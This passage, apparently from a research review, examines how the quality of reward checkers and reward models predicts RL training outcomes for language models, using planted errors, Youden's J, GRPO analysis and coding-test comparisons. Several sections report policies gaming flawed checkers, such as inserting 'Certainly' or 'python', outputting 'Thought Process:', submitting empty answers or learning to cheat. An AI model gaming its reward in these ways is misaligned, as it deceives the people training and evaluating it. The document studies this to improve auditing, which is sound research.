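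Comparing natural and induced errors within one subset would be fairer. The factual subset contains both, since some of its responses are ordinary outputs and others come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Malik and colleagues had two language models check every response and used only those on which both gave the same verdict, so an error that either checker missed can't enter the benchmark as an error. If language models are more likely to miss natural errors, this filter could affect the comparison by removing more of the difficult natural errors than of the difficult induced ones.

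There is better evidence that the benchmark ranks reward models roughly correctly. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 ordinary answers to each question, all written by one language model, across seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. A ranking based partly on induced errors therefore carried over to ordinary outputs, at least across reward models that varied widely in quality. The benchmark could still misorder two models with similar scores.

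The factual subset, which contains a mixture of errors, correlated most strongly with these choices, and the subset on staying on the question correlated less strongly. Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the seven sets of tasks, which do not directly test that skill, so it is not clear evidence against induced errors.

### Matching the errors without matching the context

Planted errors can be nearly identical to natural ones and still be much easier to detect. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three small models, without reinforcement learning, to correct themselves when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

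Each model trained on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four injected errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to write the remark and the correction, but the training did not reward them for predicting the error.

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues designed injected errors to imitate mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. To check the match, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions. They cut off each solution just before its first wrong step and generated 10,000 injected errors for that step. The exact natural error appeared among them in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model.

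They then gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error and counted how often the models recognised it:

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models did not always correct the errors they recognised. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same wrong step. Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

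The injected errors often matched the natural ones in frequency, which counts against the explanation that they included the right mistakes in the wrong proportions. For 70% of Qwen's natural errors and 30% of Gemma's, the generator had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact wrong step. Merely appearing in a large sample would be weaker evidence of a match, because an error that the generator produces only three times in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

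Where an error occurs may matter more. Wu and colleagues injected errors at random steps, whereas a model makes its own errors at steps that are difficult for it. A wrong sum is easier for a critic to catch in a calculation it can do reliably than in one where it would have made the same mistake. Auditors who plant errors at random steps could therefore overestimate how often a critic catches the policy's own mistakes, especially if both are based on the same model.

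The study concerns training data, and no separate signal scored the models' outputs during training, so it does not show that planted errors are useless for auditing a reward. The models that had to recognise errors had also been trained on planted ones, which gave them an advantage on that kind. Similarly, CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on planted bugs, had a larger lead over ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. A program that repeats each multiplication would catch planted and natural errors equally well, because its result doesn't depend on where the error came from.

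### Checking a planted set against a natural sample

A small sample of the policy's own errors can show whether a larger planted set is a reasonable substitute. The simplest check is to sort both sets into types and look for types that appear only among the policy's own errors. Suppose these types make up 15% of the policy's errors, and the signal catches 80% of the planted ones. Even if the 80% is accurate for the types the planted set covers, the detection rate for all the policy's errors could be anywhere from 68% to 83%, depending on how many of the remaining 15% the signal catches.

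For short steps with exact answers, the auditor can also repeat Wu and colleagues' check and count how often the generator reproduces a natural error word for word. Long answers rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to compare the types and positions of errors instead. It also helps to mix planted and natural errors and ask people to tell them apart. If they can, the signal may be able to as well. When Wu and colleagues prompted language models for realistic errors in early trials, the output often included an acknowledgment of the mistake, or the mistake was implausible.

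Planted and real errors should also be compared on difficulty, because errors of the same type can be obvious or subtle. Andrews and colleagues measured how easy each fault was to catch by the share of all available tests that detected it. The average was 14% for the real faults in the program called Space and 3.5% for the hand-planted faults in the smaller programs. An auditor can measure difficulty the same way, using a collection of tests or critics, and then remove planted errors until the planted and real sets are about equally difficult. The signal being audited should not be used in this selection. If the auditor keeps only the planted errors that the signal misses, the signal's measured detection rate will be zero however good it is.

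Chen and colleagues propose matching individual errors by their *probabilistic coupling*, the share of tests catching a planted error that also catch a given natural error. Suppose tests 2 and 5 catch a natural error. A planted error caught by tests 2 and 3 has a coupling of 0.5 with it, and one caught by tests 2 and 5 has a coupling of 1. The auditor finds the highest coupling for each natural error, and a low value means that no planted error resembles it.

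The same calculation could work for written answers, with several different critics in place of the tests. But with only a few tests or critics, a large planted set will often contain a high value by chance.

None of these comparisons directly shows that planted errors rank signals correctly. To check this, the auditor has to run several signals on both the planted and the real errors and compare the two rankings. The rankings will match by chance one time in six with three signals, but only one time in 120 with five. The comparison should include signals of similar quality, since almost any set of errors will rank a good critic above a terrible one.

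A sample of natural errors can also guide the choice of new planted errors. Gay and Salahirad scored each mutation operator by how closely its mutants had matched real faults. Keeping only the operators with a median score of at least 4 out of 10 removed 81% of the mutants, but the share that reproduced a fault's test failures, with or without additional failures, rose only from 19% to about 25%. Even this gain may be overstated, because they used the same 144 faults to choose the operators and to judge the result. An auditor who chooses planted errors this way should set aside some natural errors for the final check.

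## What should a given rate of missed errors do to training?

Youden's J gives a fair idea of how much a signal's mistakes weaken training when those mistakes are random. If they follow a pattern, training on two signals with the same J can produce very different policies, including one that gets almost every answer wrong.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose a checker accepts each wrong output with probability $f$ and rejects each correct one with probability $g$, whatever else is true of the output. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output then earns $f$ on average, and a correct one earns $J = 1-f-g$ more:

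$$\text{expected reward} = f + Jc$$

If the policy is right with probability $p$, the average reward in a large group is $f + Jp$. GRPO subtracts that average from each score, which leaves

$$(f + Jc) - (f + Jp) = J(c - p)$$

The constant $f$ no longer appears. With a perfect checker, the result would be $c - p$, so random errors multiply the size of the learning signal by $J$ without changing its direction.

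With a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, J is 0.7. Correct outputs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so the group average is 0.375 for a policy that is right 25% of the time. Correct outputs therefore score 0.525 above the average and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect checker, these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the checker's errors shrink both to 70% of their size.

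GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and random errors change that too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect. In this example, the standard deviation rises from 0.433 to 0.484, and the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs falls from 2.31 to 1.45, or 63% of its original size.

### Learning, drift and decline

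Rad and colleagues extend this argument from a single update to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong outputs, $b$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the only quantity on the right that can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. Wrong outputs die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. At exactly 0, nothing pushes the policy either way. A smaller positive J only makes training slower, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. They sum this up as "rate, not fate".

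An experiment tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the tests' verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
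| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. But the noisy runs with a positive J still trailed the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show these runs would have caught up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, with false acceptances doing more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last wrong outputs disappear late in training. But that part of their theory predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false rejections.

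The standard deviation is a better explanation. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, it is 0.44 with the false acceptances and 0.19 with the false rejections. Dividing J by these gives advantage gaps of 0.68 and 1.56. In the experiment's groups of eight, the gaps are closer, about 0.60 and 0.75, because most groups in the false-rejection case contain no accepted program and so provide no training signal. The formula is symmetrical, so the order would reverse for a problem the model solves 87.2% of the time. Which kind of error does more harm therefore depends on how good the policy already is.

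"Rate, not fate" also assumes that nothing holds the policy back. Many training set-ups include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. Random errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the two then balance at a strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the penalty weight. With a weight of 1 in the idealised formula, a policy that starts at 25% accuracy settles at 81% with a perfect checker, but at 58% with a checker that has the 20% and 10% error rates above. With a weight of 0.1, it ends up close to 100% with either checker.

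### How well experiments with random flips agree

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for each group of outputs together with probability $q$. This makes both error rates $q$, so J is $1-2q$.

On 90 other problems, the average share of tests passed late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20% (J = 0.6), was about 2 points lower at 30% (J = 0.4), and was much lower at 40% and above. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, since the true effect at 20% could be from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

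Even here, J does not capture how the errors are grouped. With 10% flips, J is 0.8 whether the flips hit whole groups or single outputs, but the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-output flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar difference. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Whole-group flips leave nine groups in ten untouched and exactly reverse the advantages in the tenth. When each output has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one wrong verdict, which can change how the outputs rank against each other.

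Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had assumed the opposite in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They expected that flipping rewards for single outputs would slow training without much effect on the final result, so they flipped rewards for whole questions instead. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

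The high score at the 40% flip rate, where J was only 0.2, fits the theory, but a high score on this test is weak evidence that a noisy reward taught the model which answers are right. Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. They conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training, and that the reward mostly brought out that ability.

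Other models tolerate noise less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, according to Gupta and Joshi, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that Qwen2.5-7B held up on mathematics with faulty rewards and Llama-3.1-8B did not. This may be partly because some Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

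### Why the result fails when errors recur

A systematic error breaks the derivation's assumption that every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance.

In the earlier example, the policy is right 25% of the time, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. In one version of the checker, all the errors are random. In the other, the false rejections are random, but the false acceptances all come from one kind of mistake, which makes up 15% of the policy's outputs. The checker always accepts that mistake and always rejects the other wrong outputs, which make up 60% of the total. J is 0.7 in both versions.

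Suppose the log-odds of each output grow in proportion to its average reward, and training continues until the odds of an output that always earns 1 relative to one that always earns 0 have risen 100-fold.

| | Before training | After, random errors | After, one recurring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 25% | 89% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 20% | 96% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.06 |

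The mistake that the checker always accepts now makes up 48% of outputs. It earns a reward of 1, while correct outputs average 0.9 because the checker rejects some of them, so further training would replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Without false rejections, both would earn 1 and keep their original ratio of 25 correct to 15 wrong. Accuracy would then stall at 62.5%, because every output would earn full reward.

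### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues produced all these outcomes in real training. Their problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write, and they built one known flaw at a time into that checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, then tested both models on 500 new problems:

| Checker used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
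|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

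Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. That rate of false rejections lowered OLMo's score more than the same rate of false acceptances did, but it lowered Qwen's slightly less.

Recurring false rejections did little harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Its J started near zero, so the models should have learned almost nothing. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

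Recurring false acceptances were far worse. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct working and stopped improving once nearly every output earned the reward. With "python", they began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, rather than adding the word to a normal answer, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The "python" checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training, far fewer than the checker that accepted a random half of them.

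As described earlier, the checker that accepted near misses did more harm when it accepted them on only one side of the right answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though its initial false acceptance rate was lower. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors teach the policy to aim too high or too low, while errors on both sides push it in opposite directions.

### Two predictors of the outcome

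"Certainly" and "python" differ in the behaviour that comes with each word. Egashira and colleagues captured this difference with the two predictors introduced earlier, a phrase's frequency before training and its conditional advantage. Conditional advantage reflects how strongly the phrase is associated with correct answers. It does not reflect the faulty checker's reward, which is the maximum for every such phrase.

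Four of the three-word phrases that they built into the checker show how the two work together:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer of these two did almost no damage, because the policy learned to answer correctly without ever adopting the phrase.

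The simple model with one recurring mistake cannot reproduce that last result because it treats each output separately, whereas a real policy learns habits that affect many outputs. If a rare phrase belongs to an approach that usually fails, the reward for correct answers can eliminate the phrase before the policy is rewarded for using it.

### What to measure besides the average

An average detection rate leaves out three facts that determined these outcomes. One is which errors the signal misses, since near misses, "Certainly" and "python" each had a different effect.

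The effect on training also depends on how reliably the signal misses the errors. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only half the time, the models no longer exploited the flaw and training was almost normal. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. An auditor should therefore run the signal on many outputs that share a suspected property, because one accepted example doesn't show whether the signal accepts such outputs consistently or only occasionally.

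A third factor is whether the policy can produce more of the missed errors. Egashira and colleagues also trained a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw tied to that word had no effect. But it did worse than the other models with the checker that accepted near misses, and it collapsed at most settings where they only plateaued. This was probably because it could already get close to the right answer. So a flaw that is harmless for one policy can ruin another, and an auditor has to measure the signal and the policy together.

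One set of samples is enough to estimate both predictors. For the phrase experiments, Egashira and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 640 questions from the untrained model and graded them with the exact checker, which gave them the frequency and conditional advantage of every phrase. This works when the auditor knows which property triggers the false acceptances. They knew because they had built the flaw themselves, but with a real signal the auditor first has to find the trigger.

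### How general is the pattern?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome training reaches, while its rate affects how much harm it does. They found the same contrast outside arithmetic. In one study, a judge model accepted stock phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

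Systematic errors did less damage when the policy couldn't exploit them. For example, naturally weak tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy. Answer keys containing a model's mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

This distinction also resolves an apparent conflict between studies. Those that described imperfect checkers as good enough mostly flipped verdicts at random, whereas one that described noisy data as destructive used those wrong answer keys.

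The conclusion is partly circular. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it, and in many of the studies the only evidence that the policy can do this is that it did. The phrase experiments are stronger on this point because they measured both predictors before training began.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematics, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Several of the main results each come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The choice of model could matter a lot. In one study, six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others cheated little or not at all.

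## Do better scores before training lead to better models after it?

The direct way to find out is to train two copies of a policy on the same problems, each with a different signal, and compare them on a benchmark with trusted answers. Several teams have done roughly this with test suites as the signals. He and colleagues compared TACO's tests with HardTests, Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests with CodeContests+, and Shi and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with CodeContests++. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues compared TACO's tests with new tests generated by programs that language models had written.

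All four teams trained Qwen models and tested them on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, though on different parts of it. The table gives precision for HardTests and detection rates for the others.

| Tests compared | Policy and algorithm | Quality before training | LiveCodeBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO → HardTests | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 61% → 79% (precision) | 37.0% → 39.4% |
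| CodeContests → CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | 76% → 86% | Easy 95.8% → 96.5%, medium 78.6% → 81.2%, hard 32.9% → 34.0% |
| CodeContests+ → CodeContests++ | Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 86% → 96% | 43.9% → 46.7% |
| TACO → Themis | Four Qwen2.5 7B models, GRPO | 89% → 95% | Gains of 0.6 to 1.4 points |

The tests with better scores produced the better model in every comparison, but the gains were small, and in most comparisons something besides the detection rate also changed.

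### What else changed between the runs

HardTests catches more wrong programs than TACO's tests and accepts more correct ones. On programs by a 7B model, TACO's tests rejected 21% of the correct programs and HardTests rejected 8%. On programs by GPT-4o, the figures were 25% and 4%. The difference between the trained models therefore can't be attributed to better detection alone.

The difference itself is also uncertain. He et al. used 105 LiveCodeBench problems, so the 2.5-point gap between the two trained models amounts to fewer than three problems. Training with TACO's tests lowered the policy's score from 38.5% to 37.0%, and training with HardTests raised it by about one problem. The gap was clearer with ten attempts per problem, where the HardTests model scored 64.8% and the TACO model 57.1%, a difference of eight problems.

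Another experiment by the team shows how noisy such scores can be. They fine-tuned the same model on 5,000 of its own solutions, without reinforcement learning. The model scored 36.0% after training on solutions that HardTests had accepted, and 34.0% after training on solutions that it had rejected. A random mixture should have given a score between the two, but it gave 32.8%.

In the CodeContests comparison, false rejections may matter more than the detection of wrong programs. The original tests reject almost every correct program on thousands of problems, and those problems would contribute almost nothing to training. Wang and colleagues state that both runs used the same problems, yet they describe one training set as a filtered version of CodeContests+ and the other as the original CodeContests. If the problems differed, some of the gain may come from the filtering. Even if they were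 the same, the filter favoured the new tests, because it kept only problems on which those tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

CodeContests++ provides the cleanest test of detection because its extra tests raised the detection rate by 11 to 12 points, while the share of correct programs accepted fell by only about 0.2 points. The published percentages correspond to 122 of 287 problems solved before training, 126 after training with CodeContests+, and 134 after training with CodeContests++.

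The eight-problem difference could still be luck. Suppose the two trained models got different results on 30 problems, with one ahead on 19 and the other on 11. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 20% of the time. If the tests' mistakes were random, the rise in J from about 0.82 to 0.92 should also have strengthened the learning signal by only about an eighth, but the gain from training tripled, from 4 problems to 12. Either chance exaggerated the difference, or CodeContests+ missed a recurring kind of error that training then reinforced. Shi and colleagues describe the two runs as training on "augmented" and "standard" data, so the training problems may have differed too.

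Ye and colleagues' gains are smaller but more consistent. They trained four models and tested each on LiveCodeBench and two versions each of two sets of short Python problems. The new tests came out ahead in all 20 comparisons. However, most of the improvement came from training at all. TACO's own tests raised the LiveCodeBench scores by 2.8 to 8.0 points, and the new tests added about one point more. (The paper gives one model a much larger average gain, but this appears to be an arithmetical slip. The three scores behind its average of 56.7 actually average 53.9.)

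The 95% detection rate may overstate how well the new tests detect errors. Ye and colleagues measured it on wrong programs written by language models imitating programmers of different abilities, and they used the same kind of programs to decide which tests to keep. The problem sets may also differ slightly, because the method failed to produce tests for some problems.

The effect was larger when the original tests were very weak. On 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, the reward quickly rose to nearly 1, which left almost no differences in reward within groups for GRPO to learn from. The policy's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing easy problems and those with too few tests brought it to 17.5%, and replacing the tests on the remaining problems brought it to 19.4%.

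### Five sets of tests on the same problems

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared five signals in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. A comparison of two could only have shown which one did better. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems of moderate difficulty, with about 40 tests per problem and a reward that required every test to pass.

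| Source of the tests | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75% |
| HardTests method | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O, a later refinement of CodeContests | 66.21% |
| RobustTests, Zhang and colleagues' method | 67.84% |

The first two rows are surprising. HardTests reports that, on programs by a 7B model, its full suite had a precision of 79%, compared with 42% when only the tests that a language model wrote directly were kept. A difference that large ought to affect training results, yet here the HardTests method did half a point worse.

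There are several possible reasons. Zhang and colleagues regenerated both sets of tests, checked the directly written ones against a reference solution, and limited both sets to 40 tests per problem, so neither set is the same as the one He and colleagues measured. The policy was also much stronger than a 7B model. On GPT-4o's programs, the gap in precision was only 12 percentage points (81% to 93%).

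RobustTests starts from faulty programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests. A language model writes new tests meant to make these programs fail, and a selection step keeps tests that expose different sets of faults. Leaving out either the new tests or the selection step lowered the trained model's score by about a point, and leaving out both lowered it to 65.41%.

Zhang and colleagues propose predicting training results with an entropy score that takes little compute and is higher when the tests in a suite expose different faulty programs. Suites with higher scores did produce better models. But the evidence covers only a handful of suites, and RobustTests selects tests for the same kind of diversity that the score measures, so the score still needs to be tested on suites built in other ways.

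The study also partly isolates the effect of bad tests. About 30% of the generated tests had inputs that broke the problem's rules. When Zhang and colleagues trained without filtering these out, the score fell from 67.84% to 66.02%, almost as much as when they removed both of the method's main components. Giving a small reward for passing some of the tests recovered about two thirds of the loss.

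A stricter suite can therefore detect more errors without being a better signal overall. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem on which extra tests cut the false acceptance rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.52%. The detection rate rose by 17 points, while J fell from 0.80 to 0.78.

### Much better answer checkers, slightly better models

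In mathematics, a checker can become much more accurate with little effect on training. xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify at classifying a fixed set of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

They also report that this is probably because policies learn to put their final answers in the format that Math-Verify recognises. Many of Math-Verify's false rejections on a fixed set come from unexpected formats. These rejections become rare once the policy adapts, but they still count in the score on the fixed set.

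Other repairs helped somewhat more. Huang and colleagues' hybrid, which uses a model to recheck answers that the rules rejected, added 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer. TinyV, a small model used for the same purpose, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. The rules reject some correct answers for reasons that a change of format can't fix, and recovering those answers gives the policy a reward to learn from on problems where it would otherwise get none.

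### Reward models with the same accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well it predicts the quality of the trained policy. In their synthetic setting, another reward model served as the oracle, so they could score every policy exactly. Accuracy had only a weak positive relation to policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

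One explanation is that training searches for the outputs with the highest scores instead of sampling pairs at random, and some of those outputs score highly because the reward model overrates them. Two reward models can make equally many mistakes on ordinary pairs while one makes far worse mistakes among its top-scoring outputs. Those worse mistakes hardly affect an average over all pairs.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used several reward models to train copies of the same Llama model, had people vote on the results, and looked for the benchmark metrics that best matched the votes. Pairwise accuracy on real human preferences was among the better predictors. This is more encouraging than the synthetic result, but the training used direct preference optimization, which learns from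 a fixed set of ranked responses. The policy therefore had less opportunity than it would in GRPO to search for outputs that the reward model overrates.

How informative a RewardBench 2 score is depends on what the reward model is used for. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models chose among finished answers, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation. When Malik and colleagues used reward models for training instead, the best choice of reward model depended on whether it and the policy came from the same family of base models, which a leaderboard that ignores the policy can't take into account.

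### Accurate but slow to teach

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another reason why a reward model's accuracy can be misleading. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, they prove that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly, if it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good. Reward model A gives every good output 0.51 and every bad one 0.50, so it ranks every good output above every bad one. Reward model B gives good outputs 1 and bad ones 0, except for a random 10% of outputs, where it swaps the scores. B ranks a good output above a bad one in only 81% of pairs, and most of the rest are ties. But the average score of good outputs is higher than that of bad ones by 0.8 with B and by 0.01 with A. If the training algorithm only subtracts the average score from each score, B pushes the policy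 towards good outputs 80 times as hard as A does.

GRPO largely removes this difference because it also divides by the standard deviation. The gap between the advantages of good and bad outputs would be 2.0 with A and 1.6 with B, so training with A, the accurate model, would be slightly faster. But some versions of GRPO leave out that division. Even the standard version can't help if the scores vary much more for irrelevant reasons, such as style.

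The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate a weak policy's outputs clearly but give a strong policy's outputs nearly identical scores. Razin and colleagues show that the best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

### Random rewards that raised scores

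All these comparisons treat a better model after training as evidence of a better signal, but a model can improve even when the signal carries no information about correctness. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a J of 0, so it shouldn't give the policy any information about which answers are right, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

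Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

The first is a side effect of the cap on each training step. Suppose one step can raise a token's probability to at most 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the cap at 2.4%, but a token at 90% can't reach it because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. Once a token passes the cap, high rewards stop pushing it up while low rewards still push it down. Random rewards would otherwise cancel out, but with the cap they favour tokens that were already likely. The Qwen model often reasoned in a style resembling computer code, which happened to help, and on this account training amplified that habit.

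A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, so almost any training could bring out remembered answers. Consistent with this, the model could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark it could not have seen.

The third account is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. Its supporters calculated that the bias from the cap is too small to matter. They also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, and contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain those gains. The studies used different prompts, models and caps, so the dispute remains open.

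Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training doesn't show that the signal detects errors. Only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained here depended on the rewards being correct, so reporting the whole gain as the checker's benefit would overstate that benefit almost fourfold. A run with random rewards provides a baseline. A second family of models and a benchmark newer than the policy guard against remembered answers.

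Comparing two test suites on the same policy avoids part of this problem, because both runs start from the same model and use the same benchmark. The one-point advantage of the Themis tests over TACO's is therefore better evidence about detection than the much larger gain over the untrained model.

### How much a score explains

A training signal's measured quality best predicts how good the trained model will be when the signals being compared differ widely in quality. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judge models that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues also used language models to check code. The best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

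When two graders both score fairly well before training, the lower-scoring one can still produce the better model. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that scored responses against a checklist. It was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, but it trained better policies. They also describe a process reward model that withstood deliberate attacks before training, but a policy still learned to exploit it.

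It is reasonable to choose the test suite with the higher detection rate, provided that it doesn't also produce more false rejections. Improvements of 5 to 12 points in detection have usually come with gains of 1 to 3 points on LiveCodeBench, but nobody has trained policies on enough different suites to calculate a useful correlation. Accuracy on a fixed set is a weaker basis for choosing a rule-based answer checker, because the policy can learn to avoid the checker's mistakes. It is weaker still for reward models, because the result also depends on the policy and how it searches for high scores.

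## Can a measurement before training say which errors will survive it?

Suppose a set of tests accepts programs that mishandle an empty list. An auditor who knows this before training might try to predict which tasks such programs will earn rewards on, whether the policy will still write them after training, and whether it will do worse on new tasks as a result. A method that predicts one of these outcomes may fail to predict the others. A wrong program can earn rewards without becoming more common, and a policy can learn an error without solving fewer problems if the error only replaces other failures.

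### One set of tasks, two sets of tests

Rajan's audit of coding benchmarks left open what happens when a policy trains on tasks with weak tests. To find out, Zhang trained two copies of the same small model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One copy's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task. For the other copy, about a hundred automatically generated tests per task replaced the originals. Everything else was the same.

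Each copy had five runs of 400 GRPO steps. Zhang *preregistered* the main comparisons, fixing the questions and criteria before seeing the results. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

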